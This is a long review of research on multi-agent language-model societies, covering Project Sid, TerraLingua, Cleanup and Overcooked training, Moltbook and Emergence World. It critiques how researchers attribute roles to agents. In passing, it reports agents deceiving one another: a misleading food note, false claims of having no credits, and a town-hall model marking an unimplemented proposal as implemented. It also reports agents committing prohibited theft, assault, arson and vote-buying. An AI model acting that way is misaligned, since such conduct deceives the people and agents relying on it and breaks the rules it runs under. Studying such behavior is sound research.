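The Planner's and Reviewer's roles changed how their team worked, while Anthropic saw little effect from naming a CEO. One likely reason is that the Planner's and Reviewer's roles leave less to the agents' judgment. An instruction not to state a final answer specifies exactly what to leave out of the next message, and the Reviewer's approval triggers a step in the scaffold. An instruction to take assignments from a CEO has an effect only if the CEO thinks of sensible assignments and dozens of agents keep returning to them for 12 hours.

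*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) includes a small test that shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. Agents planned a trip from Boston to New York on a $500 budget, with a search tool available. When the instructions offered the tool as optional, the older model gpt-4o-mini never used it and produced no valid plan. When the instructions named the tool as the way to get prices, gpt-4o-mini used it and completed the task. The much newer Claude Opus 5 used the tool under both instructions, so better models may need less precise wording. A developer can also have the scaffold always run the search, so that it doesn't depend on the model's choice.

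In the same work, Orogat and colleagues kept the model constant and compared agents given different kinds of role instructions with agents given none. Role instructions raised F1, a score that penalizes both wrong and missing answers, by between about zero and 58 points. Roles therefore have no typical effect, and much depends on what the agent is told to do. Yang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a role label alone does not produce the intended specialization.

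Developers can also base roles on what agents already do. *ExRole* (2026) describes a method that derives roles from records of a team's behavior, writes an instruction for each role and trains the model to act on it. On two sets of questions that require several searches, teams with these roles did better than teams with no roles, handwritten roles, random roles or the derived roles assigned to the wrong agents. The last comparison suggests that the match between agent and role helped, not just the extra text in the prompt. But the method also trains the model, so the result doesn't show that a better prompt alone would give the same benefit.

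A change in behavior improves the result if it gives the team something it would otherwise lack. Three copies of gemma-4 did not need a Planner to solve a mathematics problem, but a thousand agents working on one proof need some way to avoid doing the same part twice. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of that size, in which Anthropic told one lead to split up the work and 999 helpers to expect assignments. The team produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

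The titles alone can't explain the agents' success. The agents began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas from an earlier version. They claimed tasks in a shared database, and a proof checker tested every step. In Anthropic's first attempts at that earlier proof, agents had lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to Zhang, Peng and colleagues, a platform that recorded which pieces were still unproved and ready to work on solved the problem. The database served a similar purpose for the thousand agents. Helpers could use it to see whether another agent had already claimed a task, which they couldn't learn from their title.

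A leader can help when agents have competing claims to settle. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave each of several simulated users their own agent and had the agents share resources. In all four test environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. For group food orders, Paliskara and colleagues instead used a software rule that stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did.

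## Roles named by observers: Project Sid, TerraLingua and the Cleanup game

Anthropic described the agents in its bug-finding swarm as specialists, though nobody had given them specialties. Researchers who simulate societies of agents routinely do the same. They let dozens of agents interact in a game or on a grid, then sort them into farmers, guards, leaders or cleaners. These are attributed roles, and the studies differ in what the observers looked at to identify them.

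### How Minecraft agents became farmers

The company Altera put groups of agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things from them. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes villages of 30 agents that sorted themselves into farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, although nobody had assigned these roles.

All 30 agents started with the same personality and no possessions, and they all knew where to find the farmland, the forest, the pasture, the cave and the town hall. Their shared goal was to survive together and make the village efficient. Every five to ten seconds, each agent wrote itself a subgoal. The prompt for this step contained the agent's current subgoal and a summary of what the other agents were doing, produced by the social awareness module. The agent saw its subgoal again when it decided what to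 do next, and the software turned that decision into moves in the game.

After each run, Altera gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each agent's subgoals in sets of five and had it infer the agent's role. It labeled one agent "Farmer" based on five nearly identical subgoals about farming to secure the village's food supply. Agents wrote subgoals so often that a set of five covers less than a minute. GPT-4o did not see what the agents did in the game, so the label means that the agent repeatedly set itself subgoals about farming. The discussion in *Project Sid* describes the roles as based on the agents' actions and interactions, which could easily give readers the impression that GPT-4o had watched them work.

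The labels were also somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4o called an agent that planned a partly automated farm an engineer, and Altera notes that "farmer" would have been correct too. An explorer who looked for rare items for the village museum could have been called a curator. The number of roles in a village therefore depended partly on GPT-4o's choice of words.

The prompt for subgoals also explains some of the results. It told agents to keep their subgoal unless they had already accomplished it. Securing a food supply is an ongoing task, so a farmer had little reason to stop. Altera found that most agents kept their roles throughout the run, but it had more or less told them to, and a run lasted only 20 minutes, or one day in the game.

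In the same prompt, Altera told the agents that they could not build and must not choose to be builders, yet builders appear among the roles in its results. Some agents may have ignored the instruction, or GPT-4o may have called agents builders when they only gathered building materials. Either way, these builders probably built very little, because Altera lists building structures among its agents' weaknesses.

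### Comparing the labels with actions

Altera then compared the labels with what the agents did by counting how often agents in each role performed each action in the game. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared the soil, artists picked flowers, fishers made fishing rods and boats, and guards and builders made fences. Agents in one role rarely performed the typical actions of another, which is good evidence that the subgoals influenced their behavior.

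The comparison doesn't show how much of its time an agent spent on its role, because Altera adjusted the counts twice, within each role and across roles, to make rare actions as visible as common ones. Suppose that guards spent 98 of every 100 actions mining and 2 making fences, and that nobody else made fences. The adjusted figures would show guards doing all the fence-making, and a reader might not realize that they mostly mined. Making a fence in Minecraft also doesn't put it up; it only adds it to the player's possessions. Altera does not report whether anyone put up the fences, or whether any miner ate food grown from the farmers' seeds.

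To find out where the roles came from, Altera ran the village again without the social awareness module. The agents' roles became similar and kept changing. Altera measured the variety of roles by their entropy,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents with role *i*. (The choice of logarithm only sets the unit.) If all 30 agents are farmers, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over six roles, H is about 2.6. The loss of variety fits what happened in Anthropic's swarms, where identical agents crowded into the same projects. If the agents without the module also had the instruction to keep their subgoals, then that instruction can't be the whole reason why roles lasted in the normal village.

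But the entropy also comes from GPT-4o's labels, and Altera's comparison with game actions covers only the normal village. The experiment shows that agents chose more varied goals when they knew about one another, but not that they did more varied work or that a village with many roles fared better than one without.

In two further sets of villages, Altera changed the shared goal to building a military society or an artistic one. The military villages had scouts and strategists, and the artistic ones had curators and collectors. Since the prompt asked for subgoals in line with the shared goal, military language in the goal probably carried over into the subgoals and then into the labels. Minecraft has no action for strategy, so it is hard to say what a strategist would do differently from anyone else.

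Altera knew that an agent can say one thing and do another. In its example, an agent called Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. The part of Abby's software that writes chat messages replies "Sure thing!", while the part that chooses actions sends Abby off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. To solve this, Altera added a controller that makes one decision and passes it to both parts. *Project Sid* reports that this made agents' words and actions more consistent, but gives no figure for how often they matched.

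Two of Altera's other experiments show how much the choice of evidence matters, because one measured what agents did and the other measured what they talked about. In the first, villagers had to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest as tax. Altera measured their contributions at about 20%. After a vote lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, they paid about 9%. In the second, 20 priests preached a parody religion, Pastafarianism, in a world of 500 agents. Altera counted any agent that used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert. An agent that said it wanted nothing to do with the Spaghetti Monster would have counted, and an agent could not stop being a convert.

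### TerraLingua's tags

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study by Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gave its labelling model far more text to read. Its agents search for food on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and die when they run out of energy or reach 100 steps. They can give energy to one another, steal it, reproduce and leave written notes for others. At each step, an agent chooses one action and may send a message to agents nearby. It also writes a short private memory, which it receives at the next step.

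A run starts with 20 agents and can last 3,000 steps, which produces too much text for people to read. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the logs and assign tags from a fixed list. They call this system the AI Anthropologist.

Each line of an agent's log contains its action, its message, its private memory and what it observed. The message and the memory are the agent's account of itself. In one of the study's examples, an agent named Helper2_1 leaves a note that it is "ready to assist with energy redistribution". Its message repeats the offer, and its memory records that the note helps the group and that the agent plans to help another agent next. At that step it only wrote the note and transferred no energy. If every line of its log looked like this, a labelling model could easily classify it as a specialist in distributing energy, though it had never given any away.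 The name Helper2_1 also suggests a role, and another agent probably chose it, since parents name their offspring.

Private memory can also correct a false impression. One agent left a note warning that there was little food in the south, but its private reasoning shows that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the way clear for itself. A labelling model that saw only the note might have tagged it as help. Private text is therefore useful evidence of what an agent intended, but it doesn't show what work the agent did.

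The researchers set strict rules for most tags. The model can tag something an agent did, such as foraging or helping others, only if it can support the tag with an exact quotation from a message or note. This rules out some invented claims, but it also favors agents that talk. If an agent gathered food all its life and neither it nor anyone else mentioned it, the model would have to leave its foraging untagged.

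"Specialization", which the study defines as specializing in the same role or task repeatedly, is on a separate list of emergent phenomena with looser rules. The labelling model doesn't have to give a quotation, a time or a level of confidence for it, only a one-sentence comment that covers all of an agent's emergent tags. A second pass checks the tags against the log, but its form has no place for emergent tags. The same rules apply to "division of labor", a tag for groups. The study defines it well, requiring roles that are stable and complement each other, but the labelling model doesn't have to show that they are.

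*TerraLingua* mentions comparing the AI Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments, but its results and discussion give no rate of agreement. The paper acknowledges that the model can misclassify events. CooperBench's check was small, at 50 runs, but it produced a number. Without one for the "specialization" tag, it is hard to know how far to trust that tag.

The study's examples of divided labor are mostly texts in which agents describe a division. In one note, an agent recommends exploration for agents with open personalities and safety for neurotic ones, and mentions the agent being2's focus on safety and being0's structured planning. The note is one agent's opinion of the others, much like the personality sketches by the AI Village's organizers but based on less observation. This world has no action called "safety", so being2 may have avoided dangerous neighbors or only talked about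 doing so.

Another note divides up the map by coordinates, assigning agents to the north if *y* is above 2, to the east if *x* is above 1, and so on. But each agent sees positions relative to itself, so its own cell is always (0,0). When an agent following the note takes a step, the boundaries move with it unless it keeps track of where it has been. The labelling model had the same difficulty, because the logs contain these relative positions and its prompt warns against comparing them between agents. The simulator must track every agent's actual position, so a researcher could use its data to check whether the agents stayed in their zones.

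In one version of the experiment, agents could write notes but couldn't see any. Groups in this version received the fewest tags for division of labor, and the researchers conclude that shared notes help agents divide their work. They may well be right, but hiding the notes also removed many of the texts in which agents read and wrote about roles, so the labelling model may have had less text about roles to label. Counting what each agent did in the public logs would help separate the two explanations.

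The labels on the notes have the same weakness. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the notes by the part they played in the society. The study presents a note called "energy sharing portal v1" as an example of an institution. The note welcomes readers to the portal and tells them to share energy with the "give" action, which they already had. Notes in this world can't do anything except be read. Haiku's prompt contained only the name and text of each note, so it could not tell whether anyone used the portal.

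Some of the study's figures don't depend on a model's judgment of roles. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a note from that community, compared with 6% of other agents. Part of this difference arises because the researchers identified communities partly by who exchanged notes with whom. But the figures still measure what agents did with the notes, regardless of what the notes were called.

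### A lock-in score of 0.972

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the division of labor directly from the simulation's logs, without a labelling model. It tests whether agents reproduce the social order that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, in which people owe the most to close relatives and gradually less to everyone else.

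Their society has 18 agents, made up of two clans of six and six agents without family. It runs for 30 rounds. In each round, the agents form communities, discuss who should produce what, and then divide their labor among three resources. An agent's choice consists of three shares that add up to one:

ℓ = (ℓ_A, ℓ_B, ℓ_C), with ℓ_A + ℓ_B + ℓ_C = 1

For example, an agent that chose (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would spend most of its time on the first resource. The community then pools what its members produce and shares it according to their preferences.

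Ji and colleagues use a lock-in score to measure whether this division of labor has become stable. When the agents had balanced skills, the score rose quickly and leveled off at 0.972. When each group of agents was skilled at a different resource, the score rose faster and reached 0.985. Ji and colleagues ran each version five times with DeepSeek-V3.

A division of labor can be stable without any specialists. If all 18 agents spent a third of their labor on each resource in every round, the division would never change, but no agent would have a distinct job. Both the score and the agents' labor shares are needed to judge whether they specialized.

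In this society, agents also have little opportunity to say one thing and do another. An agent can ignore a plan it supported in the discussion, but once it states its shares as three numbers, the simulator produces the goods automatically. The score therefore doesn't measure whether an agent would keep at a job that took dozens of separate steps, as finding a venue did in the AI Village.

Nobody told any agent what to produce, and Ji and colleagues say that the agents reproduced stable specialization spontaneously, but the setup makes specialization likely. Every round includes a stage for dividing up the labor. The agents need all three resources, because extra of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. The community pools its output, so an agent can concentrate on one resource and still receive the others. In the version with different skills, the researchers gave each group its specialty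 in advance, so the higher score there mainly shows that agents did what they were good at.

The agents also have modules for reading emotions, judging other agents morally and tracking how close they are to one another. These modules do not seem to cause the lock-in. According to Ji and colleagues, labor still settled into a stable pattern when they changed the architecture, though the modules affected the details of how agents coordinated. The rules of the simulation and the tendencies of the underlying model are more likely causes. For instance, a model that tends to repeat its previous answer could produce a stable division of labor without any social reason.

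Ji and colleagues identify leaders by how often other agents adopt their proposals. This is better than counting who claims to lead, because it depends on how other agents respond. The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority. If the measure counts adopted proposals, part of this result is to be expected, because an agent that makes ten proposals has more chances to have one adopted than an agent that makes two.

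### Eaters and cleaners

The clearest division of labor in these simulations appeared in the game Cleanup, among agents that never discussed how to divide the work. Seven agents share an orchard and a river. The river fills with dirt, and apples grow back only while the dirt stays below a certain level. The team earns points for eating apples and not for cleaning, but it does well only if some agents clean while others eat.

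*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) describes training small language models to play this game. At each decision, an agent picks an option from a menu, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and ordinary software carries it out. All seven agents use the same base model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained only on that agent's decisions. The training rewarded every agent for the total number of apples the team ate, and nobody told any agent to be a cleaner or an eater.

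After training, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none, and the seventh hardly moved. Maps of the agents' movements show the eaters in the orchard and the cleaners along the river. The labels "eater" and "cleaner" summarize what the agents ate and where they went, so an agent's description of itself could not have affected its label.

The split also meets the definition of a division of labor fairly well. The agents did different kinds of work, and training had built the difference into their adapters, so it should last from one game to the next. The rules of the game make the eaters depend on the cleaners. Mao and Perrault also trained a team in which all seven agents shared one adapter and therefore behaved alike. During training this team occasionally scored around 55, but it could not sustain cleaning and eating at the same time. In the final tests it averaged 0.1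 apples per game, compared with 93 for the team with separate adapters.

Even with separate adapters, all seven agents ate apples when they had to write out their commands instead of choosing from a menu, and the team averaged about 60, with large swings between games. The training method and the menu both mattered, and neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing the labor. A more direct test would be to take the cleaners out of the trained team and see how soon the eaters ran out of apples.

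Mao and Perrault checked who did what in only one training run. Their apple counts also don't match the team's average, since three eaters with at least 57 apples each would have eaten at least 171, nearly twice that average. The counts may come from an unusually good game or from several games together, but Mao and Perrault don't explain the difference. The split itself is probably real, because the difference between about 57 apples and none is so large.

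They also call the seventh agent a "helper", although they report only that it was nearly stationary. It may have been cleaning from one spot or doing nothing. Even researchers who rely on counts can give an agent a role without showing that it did the work.

The names of actions can mislead too. Before training, Mao and Perrault had the same base model play with the game's basic controls. The agents fired the beam that cleans dirt in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions, but they never turned to aim it. In one example, the agent faces west while the dirt lies to the north, and the beam passes over sand. Sometimes agents fired when there was no dirt in sight. The team did not eat a single apple. An observer who only counted actions would have identified all seven agents as cleaners, even though they weren't cleaning the river.

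### The solo test

Mao and Perrault used another check in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup. They put three onions in a pot, cook them, dish up the soup and deliver it. The score counts the team's deliveries, so it doesn't show who did the work or whether the cooks needed each other. To find out, Mao and Perrault put each trained cook in the kitchen alone.

In the first kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate halves, and each can reach everything needed to make soup. In the second, Forced Coordination, one half has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so the cooks must pass things across a counter.

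| Kitchen | Both cooks together | First cook alone | Second cook alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 6.80 soups | 4 | 2 |
| Forced Coordination | 7.57 soups | 0 | 0 |

The pairs had similar team scores, but in the first kitchen each cook had learned the entire job and could deliver soup without a partner. Working separately, the two would have delivered six soups between them, close to what they delivered together. A good team score can therefore overstate cooperation, because it includes what the agents could have done alone.

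The cooks' choices in the first kitchen support this reading. The first cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps. The second cook chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither used the counter to pass anything to the other. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler.

The second cook may still have contributed something when it wasn't waiting, since the pair delivered more soup than the first cook did alone. Both cooks could reach the pots, so one could add an onion to the other's soup without using the counter. The solo test shows that these cooks didn't need to cooperate, but it can't rule out that they sometimes did. Mao and Perrault also give the solo results as single numbers, with no indication of how much they varied.

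We can learn little about the cooks from the zeros in the second kitchen, because nobody could deliver soup alone there. The team score is more useful, because every soup required the cooks to pass something across the counter. AI Digest ran trials of a single agent on the AI Village's goals, with reasoning similar to that behind the solo test.

Waiting can also help the team, though. In a third game, Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and a patch stripped bare never grows back. Agents using the untrained model stripped all six by about halfway through the game. After training, roughly two agents harvested while the others waited, and between two and three patches survived to the end. The number of apples eaten rose from about 77 to 98. In a log of actions, the waiting agents would look much like the second cook in Overcooked, but their waiting kept the patches alive.

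## Role-play in agent societies: Moltbook and Emergence World

Researchers who run a simulation can check an agent's role against the simulator's records, but people who read Moltbook in early 2026 had no such records. Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum on which only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in late January, and within days its agents had proclaimed a king, founded religions and called a strike. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that screenshots of these posts spread around the world and that Elon Musk spoke of the early stages of the singularity.

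The agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions, and the agent then regularly downloads a checklist from the forum and works through it. It reads new posts and may comment on one or write its own. Readers see the posts but not the owner's prompt or anything the agent does elsewhere.

### Scott Alexander's barbarian

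In *Moltbook*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten written after the forum's first weekend, Scott Alexander asks how role-play differs from the real thing. He sets aside whether the agents are conscious and proposes two tests an outsider could apply.

One test is whether a post has real causes. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. If it is working on one, complains more when the site has more bugs, and picks an online shop over another such site when its owner later lets it choose, then "annoyed" is a fair description of the agent, whatever it feels. The other test is whether a post has real effects. For example, if a religion forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, do its members stop making them in their ordinary work?

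Alexander then imagines a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man keeps asking what a real barbarian would do, and ends up recruiting a horde, robbing the bank and overthrowing the mayor. By then it hardly matters whether he is still playing. Similarly, if an agent pretends to write a program and produces one that works, it has written a program.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses all agents' roles as pretense, but it doesn't make every announced role real. By this standard, a role is real only if the agent has produced the right consequences. The man is a warlord because he has a horde that he raised himself. Being famous for his costume would not be enough, and if his brother had raised the horde, the brother would be the warlord.

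Alexander adds that an agent whose owner told it to start a religion is only following orders. That matters for studying what agents do when left alone, but an agent that runs a church on its owner's orders has still done the work and so enacted the role.

### A king, a church and a strike

An agent named Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on Moltbook. Alexander concludes that its owner had found a way to fake votes to promote a cryptocurrency. A Shellraiser coin was soon reported to be worth $4.35 million, though he distrusts that figure. The proclamation may have made somebody money, but Alexander doesn't mention Shellraiser giving any orders or any agent obeying it.

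The Church of Molt, whose faith is called Crustafarianism, produced more. An agent named Memeothy founded it, and the first 64 agents to join became prophets, who could write verses of scripture. According to Alexander, the church and a rival faith lasted through the first three days and attracted dozens or even hundreds of adherents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* cites a website that agents built for the church as an example of agents acting in the real world. DEX Screener, which tracks cryptocurrencies, lists a coin whose description calls it the church's official token and claims more than 1,000 verses.

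The prophets who wrote verses did some of what their title implied, since writing scripture is part of a prophet's work, just as sending messages is part of a coordinator's. It is unknown whether the faith changed anything its members did away from Moltbook, and finding out would require the logs from their owners' computers. It is also unclear how much of the work Memeothy did itself. Its owner says the church organized itself while he slept, but Alexander doubts this because agents at the time rarely kept any project going for long without help.

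An agent on Moltbook named ClaudeAlliance proposed a 24-hour strike for March 1, in which agents would switch to open-source models to take some business away from the companies that sell access to models. Two other agents offered to join. The number of posts on Moltbook fell by 48% around that date, but this doesn't show that the strike worked. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the forum had completely redesigned its checklist at about the same time. The strikers had also planned to change models, not to stop posting, and the posts don't reveal which models they used.

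Smaller projects sometimes worked. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one agent seems to have done so and collected the money. But by the third day, Alexander found Moltbook full of abandoned projects. Most had no supporters besides their founder. In a few cases, one or two other agents said they would help, but this had no lasting effect.

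His verdict was "not too real yet", because the barbarian could not gather a horde. He blamed this mainly on the agents' lack of stamina. The best agents of the time could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, so they could write a manifesto but not lead a movement. He expected this to change, and to some extent it has. Later that year, Opus 4.8 kept publishing another agent's writing in the AI Village for four months.

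### How much the owners steered

Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only on its schedule should post at regular intervals, and an owner who prompts it at odd moments should disturb the pattern. For 9,838 agents with at least five posts in a two-week period, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

CV = σ / μ

where μ is the average interval between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. Li counts an agent as autonomous if its CV is below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it is above 1. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li also looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including Crustafarianism, and none of them was clearly autonomous.

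These percentages are less reliable than they seem. On February 5, in the middle of Li's two weeks, Moltbook shortened the interval in its instructions from about four hours to 30 minutes. An automated agent that posted exactly every four hours for eight days and then exactly every half hour for five would have a CV of about 1.2, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Automated accounts can also be irregular because they post in bursts. When Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents, counting comments as well as posts, 99 were irregular. One of them typically acted every 0.012 seconds, which no person could do.

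Li's main check relies on an outage of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with closely supervised agents coming back first. But the outage also left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before and after it, which would raise that agent's CV if Li's calculation included the gap. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional wording and the owners' profiles, were unrelated to timing.

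Other evidence also shows that people were heavily involved. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media, which found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Alexander searched for owners' prompts and found only four reports of them, most of which amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". An agent with such a prompt may write every word of its proclamation itself, but its owner has asked for a spectacle. Steering was clearly common, though nobody has a reliable estimate of its frequency.

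### Agents that rarely answered

Responses between agents are easier to count. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads that had any comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. When one agent had commented on another's work, the other had done the same in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Li found a rate of 1.1% in a smaller dataset, and *Autoreflection* (2026) cites another study that found 4.1%.

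Kings, churches and unions all need other agents to respond, so these low figures suggest that most of the offices agents announced did not function. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which 6.7% of cooperative tasks on Moltbook succeeded. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) does find many of the statistical regularities of human communities among agents, but some of these can arise without cooperation. For example, a few posts will attract most of the comments if the forum shows popular posts to more agents.

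Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared agents' profiles with their behavior and found that 97.9% of the agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This is a poor test of whether agents enact their declared roles. Most profiles were vague, and 18% simply described the agent as a helper or assistant. Such an agent may help its owner all day without mentioning it on Moltbook. The communities were also a poor guide to what agents wrote about, since the one for travel contained nothing about travel. The result shows that a profile doesn't predict where an agent posts, but the agent may still do the work its profile describes.

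Agents did respond to Moltbook's own rules, and the people who wrote its checklist governed the forum far more than any agent that claimed to. When the forum limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Agents largely ignored advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. By Alexander's account, the agents' own attempts to deal with spammers made no progress.

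### How agents stayed alive in Emergence World

In a simulated town, the software records every action and determines its consequences, so a claimed role is easier to check. Emergence AI announced a study of five such towns in *Emergence World*, and the company's paper of the same name (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes Emergence AI as an enterprise AI startup.

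Each town had ten agents and ran for up to 15 days, and the ten occupations were the same in every town. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models. Agents could walk around, talk, publish articles, propose laws and vote on them. They could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings, though the rules prohibited all three.

Every agent had an energy level that fell constantly, and an agent died if its level reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits, the town's currency. Each agent started with three credits. Every few days, agents could pitch their recent achievements at a place called Victory Arch, and the others voted on who deserved more credits. A pitch had to include evidence, such as a published article or the log of a program. Agents could also give each other credits or steal them.

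The table combines Emergence AI's crime counts with figures from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Public posts | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 249 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 281 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 360 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 12 | 0 |

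The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but died because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Some of them submitted proposals to the town hall, but no agent voted on any. The platform let agents declare relationships, such as collaborator or rival, but they declared about one of the 90 possible links between them.

The published figures don't show that the agents kept talking about cooperation until they ran out of energy. Neither the company nor its paper measures how much the agents talked about cooperating, and they posted very little in public, though they may have said more in private conversations, which the post count leaves out. The clearest mismatch is between the proposals and the missing votes, because a proposed law needs the other agents' votes to pass. The vote count also excludes the grants that paid for energy, so it is unclear at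 which step the agents failed to keep themselves alive.

### Laws, officials and a resident who never existed

The Claude town used its institutions the most. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor. On the first day, they passed a tax on inactive agents, a standard for research claims and a system of reputation scores. Akkil and colleagues point out that the number of new articles doesn't show whether agents obeyed them. They report only that the town hall implemented the inactivity tax, whereas Altera measured how much tax villagers paid in Project Sid.

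The town hall's records sometimes listed proposals as implemented when they had not been carried out. After most agents in the mixed town had died, the survivors proposed a new resident named Lux, with the title of Metabolic Auditor. The separate language model that ran the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared among the residents. The survivors still adopted a protocol for welcoming Lux and published a letter to it. The AI Village's agents had also spent days on a mailing list that did not exist, but that error began in one agent's message rather than in an official record.

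The towns also had a police station where agents could report crimes, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) notes that reports had no effect.

Agents also often made offers to one another that did not lead to completed deals. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When Akkil and colleagues checked such offers against the records of credits and votes, they found only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all five towns. Some of the remaining offers were not broken promises, because the other agent voted the opposite way and the agent that made the offer owed nothing.

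The same records show that agents in the otherwise law-abiding Claude town made false claims about their credits. In 18 messages, agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down, when they still had some. Several of these messages repeated the same claim to different agents, so there were fewer than 18 separate lies.

### The same occupation in different towns

An agent's occupation was a paragraph in its prompt and did not limit what it could do. The titles could also mislead. The "conflict mediator", an agent named Anchor, was instructed to manufacture conflict and to use physical confrontation if necessary. In the Grok town, Anchor returned a punch within hours of the start and shouted about complacency. It was following its instructions fairly closely, but an observer who knew only its title would think it had failed at its job.

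Flora's prompt made it the resource strategist in the Claude, Grok and mixed towns, with instructions to track credits and propose taxes, bounties and penalties. Only the example from the Claude town shows it doing this job, when it proposed the tax on inactivity. In the Grok town, it threatened "tax evaders" and five minutes later stole Anchor's credits. In the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini, it committed 114 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues list by agent, including many arsons.

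Akkil and colleagues conclude that crime depended on the model, not the occupation. The risk researcher committed crimes in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok town. But the town differed as well as the model. Within the mixed town, the three Gemini agents had crime rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so the model can't fully explain the differences. Anchor, which was instructed to be confrontational, had the lowest rate of the three.

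The work of Lovely, the Claude agent that served as community anchor in the mixed town, was one of the better matches for a declared role. Its prompt told it to preserve the town's history, and it used a building tool 47 times to make a monument to the agents that had died. The capability architects were supposed to extend what agents could do, but agents across all five towns added only two new tools and used them nine times in total. The architects were not solely responsible for this, because a new tool needed a code review and the approval of 70% of the agents.

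### How far to trust the company's account

Emergence AI ran each town several times but reports one representative run of each. It says the numbers varied between runs while the general outcome stayed the same. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, ran it repeatedly with Grok agents, and also found large differences between runs with identical rules. The contrast between ten survivors and none is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of posts or crimes. The company's figures disagree even for the published run of the mixed town, with 352 crimes in the announcement and 237 in the paper's breakdown.

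The announcement is also more dramatic than the log. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft when they lived among other models. According to the paper, this amounted to one threat and two thefts by a single agent, all against Flora, which had burned down that agent's home twice. Emergence AI ends the announcement by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, and alarming behavior helps that argument.

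The models were also mostly small, cheap versions, so the GPT-5-mini town says little about what OpenAI's stronger models would have done.

Much of the prompt encouraged agents to act instead of talk. A section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION" warned that agents would lose energy and influence through empty talk. Other parts may have encouraged talk, because agents could restore their influence by publishing articles or posting on a billboard. The same passage listed punching as a way to gain influence and then called it criminal, which may have contributed to the violence. All five towns had these instructions, so the prompt alone can't explain why the Claude agents lived and the GPT-5-mini agents died, although some models may handle contradictory instructions better than others. A preference for public talk is an especially poor explanation for the deaths in the GPT-5-mini town, which published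 less than any other town.

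## Why agents announce work they do not do, and how the cases differ

The GPT-5-mini town failed, though its agents hadn't promised much. In other cases, agents announced work and then did not do it. The table compares the cases by who set the roles and what record exists to check them against.

| Case | Who set the role | What the agents declared | Record of the work | Mismatch | Strength of the evidence |
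|---|---|---|---|---|---|
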